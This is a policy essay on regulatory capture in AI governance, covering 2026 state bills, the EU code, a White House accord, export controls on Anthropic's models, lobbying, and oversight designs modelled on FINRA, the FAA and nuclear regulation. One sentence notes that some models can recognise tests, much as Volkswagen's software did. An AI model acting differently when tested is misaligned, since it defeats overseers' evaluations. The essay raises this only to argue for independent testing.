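On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks on AI. SB 813 deals with organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that Anthropic endorsed the bills in August and OpenAI endorsed them hours before the signing.

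These endorsements are weak evidence that either company wrote the laws. Neither company was on the committee's July list of supporters and opponents. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August (LegiScan's *CA SB813*), so OpenAI's announcement came too late to affect the vote.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored California's SB813. In the first version, private bodies could certify AI systems, and certification might have protected a developer from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By July 2026, the proposed text had replaced this possible safe harbour with a provision that made an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

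Other groups also influenced the July amendments. Encode, an AI safety group, complained that the governor would appoint too many members of a proposed seven-person standards commission, and the bill's author agreed to let legislative leaders choose two. After feedback from groups the committee did not name, the amendments reserved a seat for an accountant with experience of checking AI systems and gave professional accountancy bodies a role in the standards. Accountants may well have useful experience, but they could also earn a lot from a law that made audits routine.

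The commission seems to have disappeared before the bill became law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework run by the Government Operations Agency and does not mention a commission. Neither does the bill's final title, as listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Gizmodo still reported a commission, perhaps from an earlier version of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every industry. That argument may have persuaded legislators, but they might equally have wanted to avoid overlap with an online safety commission proposed in another bill.

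By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, and at least three bills had lost their audit clauses before they passed or reached their current form. Industry groups including TechNet and the Chamber had opposed AB 1405, arguing that auditors lacked credentials and professional standards. SB 813 would have provided standards, but TechNet opposed it too because other states were writing different ones. Each objection is reasonable, but together they would rule out nearly any audit requirement that a single state could pass.

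### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from almost 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion for a company with revenue of $47 billion.

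In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting. The experts invited model providers to separate workshops, while most other participants had much less chance to discuss the text with them. The experts had good reason to meet the providers, who know how they train models and would have to follow the code. But publishers and civil rights groups could not respond to what the companies said in workshops they did not attend.

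The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final safety chapter concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are closer to what labs' safety frameworks already covered. The change fits the complaint about access, but the experts may have decided that other laws should cover discrimination.

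The chapter still requires more than SB 53 does. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign at all, so even if the companies captured the drafting, they did not all get what they wanted.

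### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the federal government agreed a set of rules directly with the companies when six executives signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump at a White House lunch. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir attended but did not sign. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon is a significant gap because both companies train their own models.

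Each company promises four layers of control. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* summarises them as internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. OpenAI already had some version of all four, including a board committee and an outside review by METR and Redwood that summer. Some other signatories may have had more to change.

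The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found the document thin on detail. According to press descriptions of the terms, a company would choose its own auditor and face no set penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. Trump suggested that a committee might oversee the industry but did not say whether it could enforce anything.

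The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the text allows for the measures to become law later. Six companies could therefore draft a future law without the public hearings that a state bill receives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the result as formal self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the text and Sacks welcomed it for nearly opposite reasons, since Amodei wants binding rules to come next and Sacks would prefer to avoid most of them.

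### Rules made in private

The June executive order on frontier models shows how hard it can be to trace influence in the White House. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. Trump postponed the signing, then on 2 June signed an order asking for about 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

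PPC Land (2026) reported consultant Craig McDonogh's view that Trump had delayed the stricter version after industry objections, including from Sacks. This is plausible, but it is one outsider's account, and the companies' praise for the shorter period does not prove that they asked for it. The government kept the review framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it because nobody outside the process could tell what the companies had agreed to.

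On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power: it placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, so it switched both models off for every customer.

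Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that other companies had also warned the department. Anthropic replied that the weakness was simple and that other public models had similar ones.

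Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so the suspension probably cost it money. Its warning may have been a responsible disclosure rather than an attempt to use the government against a rival. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, the department punished one company for a problem that several shared.

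The department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again from late June, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), drawing on Reuters, described a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

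The suspension is evidence against simple regulatory capture, because officials stopped a leading lab from selling its best products. But when the suspension ended, the lab gained a role in writing the standards for its own future models. A small developer might not have had daily access to the department, or enough money to wait. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". His objection is fair for any system without published criteria, because a company that loses access cannot tell whether it failed a test or failed to persuade officials.

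### What studies of influence have found

Individual cases don't reveal much of the private contact, so researchers have also interviewed people who see it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American, British and EU think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

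| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (shaping which problems officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The industry's prestige | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of the usual accusation that incumbents want strict rules to keep competitors out. One European interviewee described attempts to raise the AI Act's compute threshold so it would cover fewer models.

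The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They showed each person a list of possible channels, which may have prompted answers. The numbers measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any rule. The interviews took place in early 2024, before SB 1047's veto and before some labs began asking for stricter laws.

A later project used news coverage instead. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes work by researchers at four universities, who report 27 patterns of corporate capture, many familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list is useful for knowing what to watch for. But journalists tend to write about conflict, so a study of news articles cannot measure how often companies give officials honest technical help.

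*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. Their influence could make rules stricter without making anyone safer. The accountants' gains in SB 813 are a small example of another profession shaping AI policy, though most AI safety groups also supported the bill.

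### Lobbying and election money

Companies have been spending much more on this influence. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of people lobbying Washington on AI rose 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025. These totals include lobbying on subjects such as chips, copyright and energy, so only part of the money concerned safety rules.

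Election spending is larger and divides the companies more clearly. The figures below date from August 2025 to February 2026, before most of the midterm campaign.

| Who gave or planned to spend | Through | Amount | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (a venture capital firm), Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million | Candidates who prefer one light national framework to state laws |
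| Meta | Its own political groups | About $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Candidates who want AI safeguards |

The two sides opposed each other in a congressional race in New York. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target, and had spent more than $1 million against him by February 2026. Public First Action planned to spend $450,000 supporting him. A legislator in another state could reasonably conclude that writing a safety bill would attract a well-funded opponent, even one that never lobbied against the bill.

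Brockman gave the group his own money, and OpenAI itself did not fund it. Nine months later he and Altman published their essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He may see no conflict, since someone can want national limits and dislike 50 sets of state rules. But the group was attacking a law that required little more than disclosure from developers, and its success would not have made stricter national limits more likely.

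The spending figures show how hard each side tried, but not whether the money changed any rule.

### Which way the rules have moved

Most of the rules ended up weaker than their first drafts. California and New York dropped controls on releases and required disclosure instead, and the White House cut a 90-day period to 30 days. SB 813 is a partial exception, because its first version could have protected developers from lawsuits and the later text reduced that protection.

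These rules are still stricter than what came before, because the United States had almost no law on frontier safety until 2025. Illinois then tried to go beyond California, with the support of two leading labs. Most of the other duties closely match what careful companies were already doing. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can publish its required transparency report as part of the system card it would normally release with a model. Putting these practices into law has some value, because it covers less careful companies and makes it illegal to mislead the public about the risks, but it places very little burden on the leading labs.

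This is better evidence for capture that keeps rules weak than for capture that shuts out rivals. The main American duties start at $500 million in revenue, and lawmakers raised that threshold when the industry complained. Even the evidence that capture weakened the rules does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Companies and trade groups clearly asked for some of the cuts, but someone who thought SB 1047 would have damaged useful research could argue that the cuts also served the public.

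Apart from the brief export controls, none of these measures has limited how quickly a lab could develop or sell a model. Companies would have far more at stake in the terms of a licence or a cap on capabilities than in reducing a fine, so they would have much more reason to fight over the wording.

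## Institutions that could hold the power, and safeguards against capture

A pacing law would have to give some institution the power to hold back products worth billions of dollars. The 2026 proposals offer three candidates. A public agency with its own experts could test models and decide which may go ahead. A self-regulatory organisation, which the industry funds and a public agency supervises, could write and run the tests. Or the government could license private bodies to check whether labs meet its rules.

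### Hassabis's proposal and its rivals

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether it was open or closed.

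Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or where a lab could appeal.

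Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* that the FINRA-style body he proposed for AI should not be "just an industry body", but that an ordinary government agency "would not be able to move fast enough". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

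Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within a week of his essay, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

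Amodei disagrees with Hassabis about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens. Ramzanali and Lenhart also want an expert agency, but with a much wider job that includes competition and data protection. Where the proposals leave gaps, the table follows the usual practice in American law.

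| | Public agency | Self-regulatory organisation | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the people in charge? | The president, with the Senate's approval | Hassabis does not say; at FINRA, member firms elect some governors and the board chooses others | Each verifier hires its own staff, and the government grants the licence |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or labs through compulsory fees | Mostly the labs | Usually the lab under review |
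| Who sets thresholds? | Congress and the agency | The organisation | The government, though verifiers interpret them |
| Who can stop a training run? | The agency, if Congress lets it | Nobody by order, though the organisation could coordinate a slowdown | The government, using a verifier's findings |
| Who hears appeals? | The courts | Hassabis does not say; at FINRA, an internal council, then a public agency, then the courts | The licensing agency, then the courts |

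### FINRA and the agency behind it

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It must submit its rule changes to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reject them, rewrite FINRA's existing rules, or remove its governors. A broker can challenge a punishment before the SEC and then in a federal court.

This arrangement provides inspectors whom the government does not have to pay. In 2014, the SEC examined only about a tenth of the investment advisers it supervised directly, while the SEC or an industry body examined about half of brokerage firms.

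The evidence on how well FINRA protects the public is less encouraging. Brokers can ask to have customers' complaints removed from its public register. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who succeeded were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The study shows that the register was failing investors, but not that brokers had pressed FINRA to design it that way. FINRA has since tightened the removal process.

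Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new interests and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. For example, an AI professor could join the board as an independent expert and later invest in a start-up that depends on one of the labs.

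Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. The SEC has had serious failures of its own. Its inspector general found that it received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business over 16 years but never investigated competently enough to uncover his fraud.

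The main difficulty in copying FINRA is that it enforces laws that Congress began passing in the 1930s, whereas Hassabis's body would start with voluntary tests and its own rules. If it later gained the power to block models, a public agency might have to review each decision before it took effect. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking one model is less drastic than expelling a firm, but a lab would argue that the two are comparable.

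### Boeing's employees and the FAA

A public agency can also hand over much of its work to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei used as his model in June, has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because it has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft. In 2009, it authorised Boeing to run a unit whose members approved designs on the FAA's behalf but were paid and managed by Boeing. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

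The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

One of the new features was software that could push the aircraft's nose down using data from a single sensor. In 2016, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA certification officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

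A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes known of problems and failed to report them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Congress then required the FAA to individually approve manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and made it an offence for the manufacturer to interfere with their work.

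Delegation does not always fail. Large American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, even though manufacturers' employees approved much of the work on those aircraft. Delegation was most dangerous where the technology was new and the FAA had stopped looking closely. An AI agency could let lab staff run routine tests but conduct all tests of new training methods and newly discovered dangers itself.

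### Verifiers who need the lab's business

Licensed verifiers would at least have a different employer from the people they check. The main American bill that relies on outside evaluators is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding audits of recursive self-improvement, though Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

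Anthropic's October draft shows how weak this design can become. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Stanciuc that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

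Nguyen and colleagues compare such payments to those in credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that grade their bonds. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match.

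Issuers did not have to offer rating agencies a bonus for a good grade, because the agencies wanted the issuers' future business. The payment rule in Anthropic's draft would not change that incentive.

### Nuclear power's two inspectors

American nuclear operators answer to both an industry body and a public regulator. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they fund it. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it confidentially. The grades circulate among the companies' chief executives, and a poor one can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does its own inspections and can order a plant to close.

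Joseph Rees described how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own inspectors, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), work together in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and its top executives soon left. INPO had seen the problem early, but management took its criticism seriously only after the NRC closed the plant.

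The NRC has also hesitated to use that power. In 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run into February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a cavity nearly through the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

INPO is probably the best model for the industry's part in AI oversight. The body Hassabis proposed could update tests every few months and share warnings between labs, while a public agency kept the power to stop a model. But most nuclear operators of the 1980s were local monopolies that had little to lose by helping each other. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and would be much more careful about what they told a rival's engineers. INPO's confidentiality encourages frankness but keeps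 the public uninformed, so an AI version would need to pass serious findings to the regulator.

### Where AI is different

Because there are so few labs, industry funding is riskier here than at FINRA, where hardly any member could apply much pressure by threatening to leave. If five labs paid equal shares, each would provide 20 per cent of the body's budget, and its threat to leave would be hard to ignore.

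Having few labs also makes a public agency more practical. In its comments on a framework with private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that with roughly five labs, a government-run assessment could be faster. If each lab submitted a new model every two months and each review took 30 days, the agency would handle 30 reviews a year, or about 2.5 at a time. With 20 evaluators on each review, it would need about 50 people. Paying them the $400,000 a year that Anthropic has advertised for some entry-level jobs would cost $20 million a year.

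Congress could easily afford that, which weakens half of Hassabis's objection to an agency. Finding qualified staff would be harder, because most people who can test a frontier model properly already work for labs or for a few evaluators such as METR. An industry body would have to recruit from the same small group, though it might match the labs' pay more easily.

Speed is a better argument for his design. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017. An AI agency that took five years would be judging models no longer in use. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. This would save time but make the result depend more on the lab's own records.

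An institution that held unreleased models from every lab would also be a major target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before the first one appears. Ratings would be public, the lab would receive a confidential report, and a small group of cleared officials would see the secret details. Without such rules, secrecy could spread until outsiders could no longer check anything.

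### Paying and choosing the evaluators

A compulsory levy would prevent labs from rewarding lenient evaluators. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the amount, so an operator cannot withhold its fee after a bad inspection. Labs could pay in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could cover the tests of smaller developers that would struggle with fixed compliance costs. The amounts should be fixed for several years, because if the levy fell whenever labs earned less, an agency that ordered a pause would cut its own budget.

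Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund the standards themselves only with non-industry money. Labs could still fund shared testing equipment, under agreements that tie the money to guaranteed access, including access to models used only internally, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either the money or the access. Relying on taxpayers or donors also has a drawback, because a hostile Congress could cut off the standard-setters' funding.

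Random assignment would stop a lab from picking a friendly auditor, and the Gujarat experiment gives some support for it. A separate lottery for each speciality would avoid sending a lab the wrong experts. But if only four teams were qualified in a field, each would still return to the same lab for about one in four of its reviews in that field. A team new to a lab might also spend much of a 30-day review learning how the lab's systems work.

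Cooling-off periods, during which departing officials may not join companies they have overseen, would reduce the influence of future job offers. They would also protect secret tests. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the public board that checks auditors' work, and he brought confidential information about upcoming inspections. KPMG used leaked lists to revise some of its audit papers before they were inspected, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case. An evaluator who took a set of hidden hacking tasks to an AI lab could do similar damage.

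A one-year ban would cover almost every employer who wanted an AI evaluator's skills, so few talented people would accept it without pay. If ten of the agency's 50 evaluators left each year and each received $400,000 for a year of leave, the agency would spend $4 million annually. That is cheap compared with losing a test that took months to build. Even with pay, the ban would put off some good candidates.

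### Opening up the decisions

Requiring rule-writers to publish their reasons would make it harder to change a threshold for one company's benefit. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. In 1983, the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a car safety rule because officials had not properly explained why they had abandoned airbags. A court could overturn an unexplained increase in an AI threshold for the same reason. A private standards body would not have to explain its decisions this way unless Congress required it.

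The usual rulemaking process takes months at best and often years, which is too slow for thresholds that depend on new tests. A regulator could instead tighten a threshold immediately, publish its reasons the same day, and take comments while the change is in force. It should have less freedom to loosen thresholds this way, because a dangerous release may be irreversible.

Inviting public comments does little to prevent capture if only companies have time to write them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that American agencies tended to change proposed rules in the direction businesses wanted, while other groups' comments had little effect. Seats on a board would give public-interest groups earlier access, but the groups would also need money to hire specialists. California's utilities regulator reimburses consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its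 decisions, ultimately at the expense of utility customers. An AI levy could fund similar payments. Adding these groups to the board would make meetings longer, and some of the new members would have to learn the technical details.

Public computing and testing capacity would help counter the labs' control of technical information. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with their own instruments and found emissions far above the legal limit. Similar independent checks would be valuable for AI because some models can also recognise tests. Renting 1,000 chips for a year would cost about $17.5 million at $2 an hour each, though an agency would also need engineers who could design tests the labs had not seen.

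Expiry dates would make a rule that froze the current ranking of labs less valuable to the labs it favored, because they would have to win its renewal. But good rules could lapse too. In October 2025, the law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed during a government shutdown, despite wide support, until Congress temporarily restored it. A safer version for pacing would let individual thresholds expire every year or two while the regulator kept its basic powers. If the regulator failed to act, the previous, stricter threshold would return.

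### When officials misuse the power

Strong public control creates a different danger, that officials will block a model to punish a company or reward its rival. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance, autonomous weapons and how far the military could use the company's models. The Cato Institute argued that the label raised serious concerns about free speech and the government's power over private business. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government, which was not a final ruling but shows that the danger is more than theoretical.

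In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules. A lab that depends on informal talks with the White House has a strong reason not to criticise the president, even if no official threatens it.

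Other agencies can also put pressure on companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation of several AI companies. He is also a vice-chair of the White House group considering how existing laws could apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Both roles may be proper, but if the same officials could also approve or block models, a company might struggle to tell a safety decision from a warning.

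In June, Amodei wrote that the blocking power must come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's fuller framework called for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad discretion. The October draft set much more specific limits. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

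These limits would make political abuse difficult, but also make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly, which is why the draft angered safety advocates. If Commerce learned on Friday that a lab would publish a model's weights on Monday, it would have one weekend to prepare a highly technical case. A judge can act quickly in an emergency, but would have little time to question the government's experts or the lab's.

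One compromise would let the agency block a model for 14 days, after which the block would end unless a judge extended it. Before the agency could issue the order, its technical staff would have to sign a written finding based on criteria published in advance. A president who wanted to punish a lab would need the staff's cooperation to start the block and a judge's agreement to extend it. A dangerous model would stay off the market during the 14 days, and a mistaken order that no judge extended would delay the lab by two weeks at most.

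Congress could also give the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But in June 2025, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without alleging misconduct, so fixed terms may offer less protection than they seem to.

Officials can also misuse their power by approving a model. A lab will nearly always challenge a decision to block its product, but nobody has the same financial reason to challenge an approval given as a favour. Public-interest groups could bring these challenges if the law let them ask a court to review an approval, though the court would need a short deadline so that opponents of AI couldn't delay every release.

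### One threshold under three designs

Suppose the rules require extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. New research suggests that models scoring 45 per cent can help criminals hack into hospitals, so someone proposes lowering the threshold to 45. Lab A is about to release a model that scores 50, and none of its four rivals has one that scores above 40.

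If a public agency sets the threshold, A can submit a long technical objection, ask friendly members of Congress to intervene, and later sue. The agency may depend on A for much of its evidence about M. Most of this argument happens in public, so rivals and safety groups can answer it. But if the agency follows the usual rule-making process, M may be on sale for a year before the threshold changes, so A may get what it wanted even if it loses the argument.

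A self-regulatory organisation could have the change ready in weeks. Its technical committee would probably include people from the labs, who could argue about which hacking tasks to count before anyone outside saw a draft. A's four rivals might support a rule that delayed only M. But if three of the five labs had models scoring between 45 and 60, most of the industry would have a reason to keep the old threshold. The result could depend more on which labs had models in that range than on the danger to hospitals.

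If licensed verifiers do the testing, A can accept the new threshold and look for a favourable measurement. Suppose four verifiers use different methods, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of scoring M below 45. If A tries all four, it has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one passing score. Assigning the verifier by lottery would reduce that to 20 per cent, and requiring every result to go to the government would make a second attempt much less useful.

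The labs would have the most influence over the threshold under a self-regulatory organisation, because their staff could help write it and their representatives might vote on it. Supervision by a public agency would help only if the agency could test M itself and set a different threshold. A public agency acting alone would give A fewer chances to influence the threshold, but it would need the power to apply a new threshold at once and hear A's objections afterwards.
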